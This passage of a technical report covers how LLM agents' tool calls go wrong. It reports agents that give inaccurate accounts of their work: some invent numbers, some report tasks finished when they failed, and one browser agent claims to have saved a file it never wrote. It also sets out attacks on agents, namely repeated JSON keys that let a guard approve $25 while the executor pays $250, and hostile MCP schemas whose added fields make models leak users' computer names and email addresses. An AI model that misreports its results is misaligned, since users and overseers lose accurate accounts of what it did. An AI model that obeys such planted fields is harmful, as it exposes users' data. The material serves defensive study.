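| Text cut off after `"amount": 2` | 2 | An error |

Parsers can also differ on strings, because JSON can write the same character directly or as a numeric code. Bray's standard warns that a program that compares names without first decoding them may treat two equal names as different.

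### Twelve parsers and identical bytes

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz looked for such disagreements with a differential test, which gives the same input to several programs and compares the results. They used a small tool that takes an action, a path and a count, and a generator wrote deliberately awkward arguments for it. Each parser received the raw bytes and returned either the call it read or a rejection. A comparison program recorded a disagreement when two parsers accepted the same bytes but read different calls, and a split when only one accepted.

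The test covered twelve parser configurations, including three settings of Python's standard parser, three Go decoders, the LangChain framework's parser for incomplete JSON and two official MCP SDKs. It also covered five schema validators: the JavaScript library Ajv and the Python library jsonschema, each in a draft-07 and a 2020-12 version, and a wrapper that fills in default values. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz withhold the names of several components, including the two SDKs, while the maintainers deal with private reports.

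Eleven parsers form 55 pairs, and in 43 of them the two parsers read at least one of 22 inputs differently. Each input had a repeated key or a disguised one, meaning a name that some parsers match to a declared field despite a difference in spelling, such as letter case. The count excludes a twelfth configuration, which served only to isolate a single behaviour.

Letter case alone accounts for 36 of the 43 pairs. The three Go decoders ignore case when they match names to fields. Six other parsers return every name exactly as written, and the two MCP SDKs accept only the exact name and otherwise use a default value. Any two parsers from different groups therefore disagree when the case is wrong. Five of the remaining pairs disagree because one of the Python settings keeps the first copy of a repeated key, which is not Python's default. The last two pairs involve an old version of a Go library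 whose maintainers have since fixed the fault.

The two MCP SDKs agreed on all 22 of these inputs but not on types. Of the 22 inputs in a second set that at least one SDK accepted, the other returned an error for 21. Twenty of those were integers too large for 64 bits, which are unlikely to appear as refund amounts in a shop. The remaining input was a number in quotation marks, which one SDK converted and the other rejected. A shop may well receive an amount like `"25"` outside strict mode.

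Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut tool calls off at ten points and gave the truncated calls to six parsers. When the cut fell between the digits of a count of 12, LangChain's parser closed the object and returned a count of 1. Another framework passed the unparsed text on as a string, and the strict parsers reported an error.

Validators also disagreed. One test schema used an older way of describing lists. The draft-07 validators accepted the schema and rejected the arguments, while the 2020-12 validators rejected the schema. *Blaze* (2025), which presents a fast validator, gives independent evidence of such differences. More than 20 validators publish their results on the official JSON Schema test suite, but only twelve had a perfect score for version 2020-12, and some that passed the suite still made errors in Blaze's evaluation.

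All pairs of parsers agreed on the harmless control inputs. The results for the 43 pairs therefore show that awkward text can make most parsers disagree, but not how often ordinary calls do.

### Ordinary calls and public schemas

Components can also read ordinary calls differently, mostly because of default values. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 1,120 calls from six commercial models for four tools, one of which had an optional field with a default. Five of the six models left that field out in all 40 of their calls, so a component that fills in defaults and one that doesn't ended up with different arguments every time. This is how the refund without a reason got past the shop's guard. In OpenAI's strict mode, which makes every field mandatory, the models always wrote complete calls and the difference disappeared.

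To find out how many real tools have such schemas, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz collected 5,778 tools from 106 public MCP servers (the 100 most used in the Smithery registry and six official reference servers). Every tool accepts undeclared fields at the top level, and almost none specify which version of JSON Schema they use.

Of the 4,693 distinct schemas, 558 (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts depending on which component read them. For 17 of these, validators disagreed about whether the schema itself was valid. The other 541 differed because some components fill in defaults, and the shop's refund schema would belong to this group.

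The survey counts opportunities for disagreement. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz read the schemas without running the servers, so the figures don't show how many of these tools are used with a guard that ignores defaults and an executor that applies them, or how many of the defaults matter. A default that decides whether a refund needs approval can do harm, unlike a default page size of 20.

### What ten models copied

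An outsider who controls only what the model reads has to get the model to write a repeated key into a tool call. To test whether models would do this, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave ten models a document that asked them to copy twelve marked items exactly, including repeated and disguised keys. The models then had to call a second tool. In 25 trials per model, none wrote a repeated or disguised key into that call.

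The evidence on exact repeats comes from only three of the ten models, the two OpenAI models and Llama-4-Scout, because only they returned raw text. For the other seven, the API or hosting service returned an object it had already parsed, and parsing would have removed any second copy. The three that returned raw text wrote no repeated key in 75 trials, or in 120 more with four other phrasings that asked for both copies.

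The models did copy such keys into strings. Some tools take a whole JSON document, such as a settings file, as a single string argument. When asked to reproduce settings exactly in one of these arguments, the models kept a repeated or disguised key in 228 of 248 calls. That followed the instructions, but the tool's server later parses the string, and the same disagreement between parsers arises inside it. In the survey, 24 tools take JSON text this way. This is stated only in their written descriptions, so a program that reads the schema treats the argument as an ordinary string.

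A model can resist prompt injection and still copy values in this way, so a test for one behaviour doesn't measure the other. Qwen3.8-27B never obeyed an instruction hidden in a document (0 of 25 trials) but copied a marked value from the document into its call in 19 of 25. Llama-3.3-70B obeyed the instruction in all 25 trials and never copied the value.

Changing the schema worked more reliably. A tool server can republish a familiar tool with one extra required field, and the model will treat the field as part of the task. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tried this with a file-reading tool on gpt-5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, adding a note that explained what the field should contain. The models put the name of the user's computer in the field in 29 of 30 trials. This report calls that a field injection.

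The user in those trials told the model to follow the note exactly, which made the result more likely. With neutral requests, the computer's name still appeared in 23 of 30 trials. Without the note, the models filled the field in 24 of 25 trials but always with a harmless value, so the schema made them write something and the note determined what it was. On ten tools from an agent benchmark, each with one added field, the user's email address leaked in 133 of 150 attempts. Anthropic's safety classifier stopped the other 17.

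Each of these experiments used one document or a few phrasings, with the providers' default settings, so the percentages may not hold for other wordings.

On benchmark tasks, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz also got guards to approve one action while the executor performed another. Published security advisories for the MCP Go SDK and Envoy AI Gateway describe the same kind of fault.

### Why strict validation did not suffice

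Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested whether a guard can block attacks by validating every call against its schema before approving it. They used 7,412 crafted inputs, with a guard that keeps the first copy of a repeated key and an executor that keeps the last. Without any defence, 361 of the inputs made the executor carry out the attacker's action. With strict validation, 352 still did.

The refund shows why validation made so little difference. The validator checks the object the guard's parser built, in which the amount is 25, a valid value. The executor then parses the original text again and gets 250, which is also valid. Adding more rules about amounts doesn't help much, because no rule can compare the two readings. A `maximum` of 100 would stop the $250 refund only if the executor enforced it too.

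A guard that parses and checks the call once but then forwards the original bytes has the same weakness. All 361 inputs still worked against it.

A guard can also parse each call with two parsers and reject it if they disagree. This caught the exact repeats, but only because the two parsers happened to treat them differently. Two settings of Python's parser both missed a disguised key that the executor's library read as a declared field. The guard would have to include the same version of the executor's parser to guarantee catching everything.

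A provider's strict mode doesn't cover bytes that a gateway rewrites afterwards, and it doesn't protect against a schema that a hostile server supplies.

### Parsing once

The defence that worked removes the second reading of the original text. One component parses the call, and the guard and the executor both use the result. Suppose this call arrives:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 25, "amount": 250, "refund_to": "card-8812"}
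```

The shared parser reads it once and, if it keeps last copies, finds an amount of 250. It then keeps only the fields in the schema that the shop has approved, which removes `refund_to`. Finally it adds the default reason, so the object becomes:

```json
{"order_id": "A-1047", "amount": 250, "reason": "other"}
```

The guard reads an amount above the limit and a reason that needs approval, so it sends the call to the manager. If the manager approves, the executor receives this parsed object, not the original text. A shared parser that kept the first copy would be just as safe, because the guard would approve and the executor would pay the same $25.

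Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz recommend going further and rejecting repeated keys and names that differ only in letter case. That seems right for a refund, since nothing in the text shows which amount the sender meant. Some parsers already offer this. Version 2 of Go's standard JSON package rejects repeated keys by default. When it was also set to refuse unknown fields, it rejected all 22 inputs with repeated or disguised keys.

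The shared parser must treat JSON text inside strings the same way, and remove undeclared fields from nested objects as well as the top level. With all these parts in place, none of the 7,412 inputs got through on any of six combinations of guard and executor. The defence blocked none of the 1,120 ordinary calls and filled in the missing default in 200 of them. Each part was necessary. For example, when the parser left JSON text in strings alone, up to 148 of the crafted inputs succeeded from inside a string.

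Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz designed both the defence and the attacks on it, so someone else may find inputs they didn't think of. But the zero result has a structural explanation, since the executor no longer parses the sender's bytes itself. The tests also used real parsers, although the researchers wrote the guards' policies themselves.

The prototype doesn't check types or follow the keywords `oneOf` and `anyOf`, which offer alternative schemas for a value. An operator has to mark each argument that contains JSON text, and none of the surveyed schemas includes such a mark. A shared parse also can't correct an amount that the model got wrong.

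The same design applies when the guard is a person. An approval screen shows the call as one parser reads it, so the manager might click "approve" under "$25" while the executor prepares to pay $250. Showing the raw text instead is a poor remedy because people overlook a repeated field. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz suggest that, until a shop has a shared parser, it should log what the executor receives alongside what the guard approved. The log reveals a mismatch only after the payment has been made.

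### One canonical form

Within a single program, the guard can pass its parsed object directly to the tool. If the executor runs on another machine, the object has to be converted back to text, which the executor then parses. This second parse is harmless only if every parser reads the text the same way.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, define a canonical form for JSON, which means one prescribed way to write each object. It forbids repeated names and spaces between tokens, fixes how to write numbers and special characters, and sorts the names. The approved refund becomes:

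```json
{"amount":250,"order_id":"A-1047","reason":"other"}
```

An amount written as 25, 25.00 or 2.5e1 always comes out as `25`. The scheme is mainly for digital signatures, which need two programs to produce identical bytes from the same object, but Rundgren and colleagues also allow programs to send each other the canonical text. They admit that this text is less pleasant to debug, since it puts everything on one line and lists a person's address before their name. The document is informational, not an official internet standard.

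Canonical form solves only part of the problem. It applies to an object that some parser has already built, so if a lenient parser has silently dropped the first `amount`, the scheme has no duplicate to reject. The scheme also treats `amount` and `Amount` as different names and keeps both in the canonical text, where a Go decoder could again treat them as the same field. It adds no defaults and removes no undeclared fields. The guard therefore has to handle duplicate names, names that differ only in case, defaults and undeclared fields before it writes the canonical text.

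Rundgren and colleagues require numbers that don't fit JSON's usual number format to be written as strings, and they point out that applications would presumably not store money as floating-point numbers, because decimal amounts get rounded. A shop that follows this advice would declare `amount` as a string and send `"25.10"`. Its programs should convert the string to a number only after parsing. In the RFC's example, a parser that converts too early writes `"055"` back out as `"55"`, and the signature no longer matches. The same mistake could turn `"25.10"` into `"25.1"`.

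Someone between the guard and the executor could still alter a canonical text. In the tested defence, the guard seals the call and its ID with a secret key that it shares with the executor, and the executor checks the seal before parsing anything. Without the seal, inserting repeated keys into the call in transit worked against five of the six executors. The seal doesn't stop an attacker who has the secret key. It also doesn't stop the same sealed call from arriving twice while it is still valid, so the executor should record which calls it has run to keep the shop from paying an approved refund twice.

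### Closing the schema

Every program reads the added field in the familiar tool the same way, so this case doesn't depend on parsers disagreeing. The guard had an approved copy of the official schema, but that schema allowed extra fields, so the guard accepted the added one and logged only the fields it recognized. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz set `additionalProperties` to `false` in the approved copy, the guard denied every call that carried the field, 74 for the file reader and 133 for the benchmark tools.

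The shared parser removed the field instead, with a similar result. The hostile server rejected the calls because its own schema required the field, and no user data leaked. Denying the call is probably better where an undeclared field is unexpected, since the operator then learns that the two schemas differ. Both approaches work only if the guard keeps its own approved schema, because a schema downloaded from the server before each check would declare the attacker's field.

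Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but it recommends `additionalProperties: false` only for tools without parameters. Its example schemas with parameters all allow undeclared fields, so a developer who copies one gets a validator that accepts them. This may partly explain why every tool in the survey accepts undeclared fields.

Closing a schema can also make it reject calls it should accept, because `additionalProperties` recognizes only the fields declared in the same part of the schema. Suppose the shop keeps the common refund fields in one closed schema and uses `allOf` to combine it with another that adds `store_id`. The closed part treats `store_id` as undeclared and rejects every refund that includes it. The JSON Schema keyword `unevaluatedProperties` solves this by taking into account the fields from all the combined parts. However,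 draft-07 doesn't have this keyword, and a draft-07 validator that ignores unknown keywords would leave the schema open.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) addresses that risk by requiring clients and servers to support version 2020-12 and to return an error if a schema names a version they don't support.

### A check within the protocol

MCP already has one rule to prevent a tool call from being read in two ways. Since the July 2026 revision, clients that call a server over HTTP copy the tool's name, and any arguments the server has selected, into the request headers. A load balancer or gateway can then route the call without parsing its JSON body. However, a dishonest client could write one value in the header and another in the body, so Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* requires the server to compare the two and reject the request if they differ.

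A gateway that checks a refund's `order_id` in the header can therefore rely on the server to use the same order or refuse the call, even if the body contains the field twice. A gateway that parses the body itself has no such assurance. The original Model Context Protocol proposal also warns that a matching header does not prove permission, because a model or a malicious client may have chosen the value. The gateway still has to check whether the customer is allowed a refund on that order.

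The rule covers only arguments that the server's schema marks for copying, and arguments of type `number` can't be marked. Because `amount` is a `number`, the shop would have to redeclare it as a string or as a whole number of cents before marking it.

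## Experiments on consequences: what a wrong field does downstream

A call with the wrong order number can pass every check and still turn out harmless. When the tool returns the details of the wrong order, A-1074, the agent may notice that the customer's name doesn't match and call again, or it may tell the customer that everything is settled. Tests such as OrderBench, which counts wrongly accepted orders, end before the tool returns a result. Several experiments from 2026 also follow the tool's result, the agent's next steps and the answer that reaches the user.

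### One wrong argument

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, gave agents tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools, and corrupted one argument in the first tool call of a run. After the model wrote the call, the software swapped in a wrong value that still fitted the schema, such as Manchester instead of London, or another patient's number. The tool ran the altered call and returned the result to the agent, which could discover the error only by noticing that the result didn't fit the request.

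Agents fail many of these tasks without interference, so the error rate of the corrupted runs alone does not show the effect of a wrong argument. Gurram therefore paired each corrupted run with a clean run of the same task by the same model, with the same prompt and settings. The difference between the two error rates estimates that effect. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the error rate was 52.4% in clean runs and 74.5% in corrupted runs, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Only the corrupted run was wrong in 286 pairs, and only the clean run was wrong in 47.

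This average includes 351 pairs in which neither run executed a tool, so there was nothing to corrupt. In another 376 pairs, the corrupted run executed at least one call and none of its calls failed validation. Errors in those pairs rose from 26.3% to 71.0%, or by 44.7 points. This is closer to the shop's question of what happens when a valid call with a wrong value goes through, but the estimate is less rigorous because Gurram chose these pairs by what happened in the corrupted run.

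Gemini 2.0 Flash's increase of only 0.6 points is weak evidence that it was immune to the corruption. It executed no tool in 165 of its 175 corrupted runs, and about 95% of its answers were wrong with or without the corruption.

Agents rarely repaired the damage. In 157 of the 286 tasks that failed only with the corrupted argument, the agent never executed the call with the right value, although it had written that value itself in 152 of those 157. Gurram also tested a monitor that stops an agent after repeated tool errors. It fired no more often on runs with a valid but wrong argument (3.2%) than on the same tasks without one (3.5%), because the corrupted call runs normally and produces no error to count.

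### Why the model judges missed the effect

Gurram scored the runs with a validator, an ordinary program that uses no language model. It marks a run as correct only if the run meets every condition that applies:

| Condition | What it would mean for the refund |
|---|---|
| The agent executed the required tools, in the required order | It looked up the order before it paid |
| The executed arguments match the request | The call was for A-1047 and $25 |
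| The data ended in the right state (for tasks that change data) | The account shows one refund of $25 and no other |
| The values in the answer come from the right tool results | The customer reads "$25" |

The validator can check these conditions because it can use the simulators to compute what the correct call would have returned. It takes the correct arguments from the request, since the benchmark's stored answer key contradicted the request in 360 of 945 tasks. The validator's verdict differed from that of the majority of three human annotators on 18 runs. Gurram compared those runs with the correct tool results, which supported the validator in 16 cases and the annotators in none.

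A panel of three model judges scored the same pairs and found that the error rate rose by only 2.5 points, from 67.2% in the clean runs to 69.7% in the corrupted ones, which could be due to chance. The judges compared each answer with the benchmark's reference text, which describes the task without giving the answer. A typical reference is "Weather analysis for Mumbai", which doesn't help a judge decide whether a temperature is Mumbai's or another city's. The judges also marked most of the clean runs wrong, so the corrupted argument could turn few answers from right to wrong. Under a simpler score based on words shared with the reference, the error rate was 3.2 points lower in the corrupted runs.

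This is weak evidence against model judges in general, because these judges had no correct values to check against. But it is a good reason not to grade a refund agent by comparing "Your refund has been processed" with "Refund issued", since either message could describe a $250 refund. Earlier versions of Gurram's paper relied on such judges, and Gurram withdrew several claims after rescoring the runs.

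The validator counts a corrupted argument that the agent never corrects as an error, even if the final answer is right. Without this rule, the 22-point effect would still be about 20 points, because the final answer was also wrong in 135 of the 157 uncorrected cases.

The test conditions are a more serious limitation. The prompt described the tools but left out their schemas, so models had to guess field names and wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. Showing the schemas raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on clean runs from 28.2% to 54.5%. The models, which range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o3-mini, are also well out of date, and newer ones may notice a mismatched city more often. The result is better evidence that wrong arguments spread into answers than of how often this happens in current agents.

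### Searches that ignore part of the request

In Gurram's experiment, the tool did exactly what the altered call asked. Real services may instead discard a value they don't recognize and still report success. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four requests to a commercial people-search API, changing only how they wrote the job level and the company size:

| `seniority` | `employees_range` | People found |
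|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | Left out | 160,884 |

All four responses had HTTP status 200 and no error message. The service's value for vice presidents is `vp`, so the longer name matches nobody. The range also needs a comma. With a hyphen, the service returns as many people as with no range, which suggests that it ignored the range.

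No single response reveals this, so Li and colleagues compare three. Call C leaves out the field under test, call A adds a valid value for it, and call B adds an altered value, such as a synonym or a different format. They then compare the number of results and the identities of the first five:

| Response to call B | What happened to the altered value |
|---|---|
| An error | The service rejected it honestly |
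| Same as A | The service understood it |
| Empty, although A was not | It silently emptied the result |
| Same as C | The service silently dropped it |
| Anything else | The service silently reinterpreted it |

For company size, search C has no range and returns 160,884 people. Search A writes the range with a comma and returns 28,417. Search B writes it with a hyphen and returns the same number as C, so the service has dropped the range. For job level, `vp` returns thousands of people, while `vice_president` returns none.

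Live databases change between calls, so Li and colleagues sent call C twice to measure this noise. One count fell from 3,216,043 to 3,216,042 within two calls. They also excluded fields for which even a valid value made no difference. The service may always ignore some of those fields, in which case the true rate of silent failure is higher than the measured rate.

The test sent 219 altered values to services from 27 vendors. Among the values that the services did not understand, they returned an explicit error in all 111 cases where the field had a machine-checkable constraint, such as an `enum` or a numeric limit. They failed silently in 44 of the 61 cases where the constraint was stated only in prose.

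Li and colleagues reached every service through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' APIs through one gateway, and Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors by rejecting the values before they reached a vendor. The result therefore shows what a validator can do with a complete schema, not that vendors with better schemas handle bad values more honestly. A company that calls a vendor directly has to run such a validator itself.

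The authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. They argue that the findings reflect badly on the vendors without favouring Monid, but Monid sells a validating gateway and would surely welcome evidence that such gateways catch errors. The authors did release an identifier for every call so that others can look up the results.

To see how common such fields are elsewhere, Li and colleagues also audited 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public OpenAPI documents, which describe web APIs with schemas. Only 7.5% of the parameters listed their permitted values, and only 15.2% had any constraint that a machine could check. These figures overstate the problem, because many fields, such as a free-text search, need no constraint. More usefully, 40.1% of the documents stated in prose at least one constraint that their schemas left out. Only 0.3% of parameters had their permitted values listed in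 prose alone, compared with 2.4% on Monid.

### What the agents told their users

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. One field, `department`, accepted 18 terms, but its description gave only "executive" as an example. All 88 scored attempts failed silently. The models wrote sensible values such as `human_resources` where the service required `hr`. When a field's description listed all the accepted terms in prose, only 9 of 178 attempts failed silently.

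Moving the vocabulary for `department` into the schema as an `enum` cut silent failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89, but some of those 89 searches may still have returned the wrong people. Some tasks asked for engineers, and the accepted terms that Li and colleagues recovered by trial and error include none for engineering, so a model that follows the `enum` has to choose another term, such as `it`.

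In a car search, the description of the vehicle condition field read "used or new", although the service also accepted `cpo` for certified pre-owned cars. When the task asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models wrote `used` in all 23 calls and got a list of ordinary used cars. Li and colleagues call this a semantic downgrade. The three-call comparison can't detect it, because `used` is a valid value that the service applied correctly. In this case, adding the missing term in an `enum` solved the problem.

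In 94 full conversations, the agent got an empty result. It tried another value in only 11 of them (12%), which Li and colleagues count as noticing the failure, and none of the retries worked. Some models looking for security staff tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was `it`. Another model dropped the filter and got 42,619,384 people.

Most answers were hedged, but 41% stated or implied that no such people exist, and 28% did so without hedging. One agent reported that US companies have no people in engineering roles. In 12% of the conversations, the agent invented a number.

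These results come from a few fields. Tests on two other vendors produced no silently empty results, partly because models already knew the standard language codes that one of them used. The danger seems greatest when a service uses its own vocabulary and documents it by example.

### When a warning is not enough

Newer models have the same weakness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public research APIs with requests containing plausible mistakes, such as a slightly wrong filter name. Eleven failed silently at least once, and one returned a count 691 times too large. These results are useful support for Li and colleagues' findings because the tests didn't involve Monid.

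Dip and colleagues then built their own services, which silently mishandled filters and returned wrong counts, and tested whether agents would report the faults. They also wrote a check that exposes many such faults with two extra queries. Suppose the shop asks how many refunds in May were for damaged items. That count plus the number of May refunds for other reasons must equal the total for May. If the true counts are 40 for damaged items and 160 for other reasons, the total is 200. A service that ignores the reason returns 200 for all three queries, so the check fails because the first two counts add up to 400.

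The table gives the share of runs with a wrong answer when the service was faulty. In the last column, the software running the agent withheld any count that failed the check, and accepted only answers that had passed it:

| Models | No check | Warning | Warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" | Count withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0% | 70.1% | 18.2% | 1.7% |
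| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

A plain warning greatly helped one model but barely helped most of the others. The open models often mentioned the warning but reported the number anyway. Allowing models to give no number made a large difference, but only withholding the count worked on every model.

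Withholding prevents wrong answers mostly by leaving questions unanswered. With a faulty service, the open models' share of correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check misses any fault that keeps the sums consistent. On six kinds of fault that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing the method, the share of wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### The bonding station that did not exist

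An agent can also mistake an empty query result for evidence that nothing is wrong. *The Semantic Training Gap*, a May 2026 preprint by Chethan of Siemens, describes an agent that answered questions about a simulated factory. Asked about defects at the bonding station, it searched the database for `BOND-1`, but the station's identifier was `S4`, so the search found no rows. The agent reported excellent quality with no defects, although the bonding station had the highest defect rate on the line that week.

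Chethan then ran 72 queries across six simulated plants with the model Qwen3-32B. When the arguments were plain strings, the model invented an identifier in 31 queries (43%). According to the paper's text, 27 of those 31 returned empty results that the agent took to mean "no data" or "no issues", and only four caused a database error. The results table seems to list the 27 empty results separately from the 31 invented identifiers, so the exact split is uncertain.

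When the schema listed the valid identifiers as an `enum`, the model invented none, and all 72 queries returned correct results. The constrained version also gave the model background information about each station, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the `enum`. Chethan thinks the `enum` alone would have prevented most of the invented identifiers, which seems right, since it rules out `BOND-1`.

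This result comes from one older model in simulated plants, so we can't use 43% as an estimate for industry. But the same thing could easily happen at the shop. An agent that looks up complaints about order A-1074 instead of A-1047 will probably find none, and may conclude that the customer never complained.

### Commands that change on the way

Another program can also change the agent's correct value before it reaches the tool. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, looking at shell calls, the text commands with which coding agents run other programs. Parser disagreement can arise here because a command passes through several programs, each of which may interpret quotation marks and backslashes again. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which tries to print the value of a variable named `test` instead of the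 word.

Yang and colleagues define intent-execution correspondence as a match between the action that runs and the action that the model's text specifies under the tool's description. They treat the text as the intent, even if it was a mistake, to separate the model's errors from errors introduced on the path from text to execution. To measure correspondence, they replayed recorded commands, replacing the real program with a harmless one that reported what it received. They parsed the original and received text with the receiving program's own parser and compared the results.

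The main sample contains 47,828 calls that Claude Code and Codex made for six developers on Windows. The path changed 1,199 of them, or 2.5%. All the changed calls were among the 11,982 with features that put them at risk, such as backslashes, quotation marks or long text. Of the at-risk calls to Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% changed.

Most of the changes in that tool merged pairs of backslashes. In 535 of 663 such calls (80.7%), the wrong action ran and the agent received no error. Very long commands were cut short instead, and all 11 that ran failed with an error.

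The problem depends heavily on how the software starts the shell. On Linux, all 161,214 Codex calls recorded by two outside developers arrived unchanged. Commands did change on Linux in tools that typed them into an interactive terminal or rewrote them first.

An error message doesn't always help the agent, because it may attribute the error to the wrong program. Of 426 parse errors in the Windows sample, 306 occurred because the path had damaged valid text, but each message described an error in the agent's own command. The agents recovered from 162 of these by retrying, which took two to eight steps. They gave up on 30 after retries and never retried the other 114.

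In a separate test, 13 models had to save a code change with a message containing quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the launch method damaged it, and only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent still reported that it had finished.

Yang and colleagues' remedy passes the command through a channel that the damaging program doesn't parse, such as a file, or refuses to run the command if no such channel exists. With the agents' recorded actions held fixed, the remedy repaired 137 of 173 benchmark failures in which the path had changed a call. Showing the agent what it had sent and what had arrived made no significant difference. The software's developers have to repair the launch method because the agent can't do so from inside it.

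### Loud and silent failure

A loud failure produces an error that the agent or the user can see. In *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, a 2026 study of corrupted model state, failures were loud when the corrupted output didn't parse, and the service only failed to respond. In the harmful case, stale data from one customer's session entered another's, and the model wrote a schema-valid call that named the wrong customer in all 10 runs. No backend executed those calls, and a backend that independently checks the customer's identity would have refused them.

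A tool's silent failure stays hidden from the user only if the agent does not disclose it. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a call that appears to succeed but provides information inadequate for the task, with nobody adequately disclosing the limitation. If a service returns only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, the agent can still prevent the harm by saying that the list is incomplete.

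Agents are much more likely to be honest about a missing value when the tool reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had models request a value from a tool that never returned a usable one. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value without warning or gave a false reason for withholding it. When the tool reported a server error or a timeout, none of the answers were dishonest. When it reported success but had replaced the value with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of the answers were dishonest.

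Instructing the model to write `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before each answer cut the overall rate from 14.10% to 0.87%. Software can read that line and stop a failed lookup before it affects a refund. The main results come from one older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with simulated tools, though three other models showed the same general pattern.

An error might seem to cost the agent a chance to finish the task. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, tested this by making the same tool fail at the same point and varying only what it returned. Each task had another route to the right answer:

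| What the tool returned | Correct answer | Fabricated answer | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, with no error | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| An empty but valid result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The clear refusal led to fewer fabrications and more correct answers, probably because it gave the agent a reason to look elsewhere. With partial data, an agent could add up half the rows of a sales table and report the sum as total revenue. *When Tools Fail* (2026), which introduces the ToolMaze benchmark, similarly found that agents' recovery rates were 37.15% lower after hidden failures than after explicit errors.

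Loud failures still cause problems. In Kaynar and colleagues' main experiment, agents that met a file they had no permission to read reached the right answer in only 6.6% of runs, and 78.1% ended in an honest failure. For the shop, an honest failure means that a customer waits for a refund and an employee has to step in, though the employee can at least see what went wrong.

An error message's wording also affects how much it helps an agent. In Li and colleagues' tests, the errors from Monid's gateway named the faulty field and listed its permitted values, which is enough for an agent to correct the call. The vendors' own error messages contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent could do little more than guess.

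Guessing and retrying are safe for a search but risky for a payment. Dip and colleagues tested a simple remedy that sends every call twice and uses the second response. It did well on faults that cleared after one call, but it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run. This is another reason for the shop's executor to keep a record of the refunds it has already paid.

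## Observations of deployed software: field studies and vulnerability reports

Researchers caused most of the failures in the experiments by corrupting an argument, forging an email or writing awkward JSON. Evidence from deployed software, such as bug reports, usage records and security advisories, can show whether the same failures occur when nobody stages them. The largest gap in this evidence is that bugs nobody notices are never reported.

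### Agents that operate a screen

Some agents use other software through its windows and buttons, as a person does. The model writes a structured action, such as a click with a pair of coordinates, and ordinary code turns it into a mouse event. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 such open-source agents for the web, the desktop and phones.

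They started from about 2,000 bug reports on GitHub, narrowed them to 208 candidates and confirmed 99 defects. For closed reports, they relied on the developers' own discussions and fixes. For open ones, they reproduced the failure, using 62 tasks that they ran 20 times each. They then searched the other 39 programs for each of the 99 mistakes and reproduced every match, which brought the total to 335 failures:

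| Where the failure began | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the screen | 88 | 26.3% |
| Planning the next step | 104 | 31.0% |
| Executing the action | 82 | 24.5% |
| Reporting the result | 61 | 18.2% |

The execution failures include broken tool calls like those in the refund example. In 63% of the programs, the parser failed at least once to turn the model's output into an action that the program recognized. One agent's parser expected bare JSON and stopped when the model wrapped it in a Markdown fence, a habit that Verma found in Claude Haiku 4.5. Another agent's model called `functions.click_tool`, which wasn't a registered tool. A third agent crashed because the model wrote `x=331 y=79` without a comma.

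In a quarter of the programs, the call was valid but an adapter changed its meaning. An adapter is the code between the parser and the executor that fills in defaults and rewrites arguments. In the desktop agent autoMate, the model's call specified a scroll of 200 pixels, and the adapter replaced this with a system setting of 500. The adapter in pywinassistant expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. When a web agent had to enter the solution to a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep programs out), its adapter passed on the placeholder `<CAPTCHA_TEXT>` as the answer.

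Checking the model's output would not catch the first two of these errors, because the output was correct. The shop would have the same problem if its adapter replaced every requested amount with a standard refund of $50. Shao and colleagues found an average of 1.7 such cases in each of the ten affected programs, or about 17 of the 335 failures. These cases are fairly rare in this collection, but they are harder to notice than a crash.

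Even a correct call that reaches the executor unchanged can fail. The agent UI-TARS-desktop tried to send a WhatsApp message and clicked at the right coordinates, but its own transparent status window covered the button. The operating system delivered the click to that window, so the message was not sent.

Of the 335 failures, 119 (36%) produced wrong behaviour without stopping the program. In one, a browser agent reported that it had saved a file it had never written.

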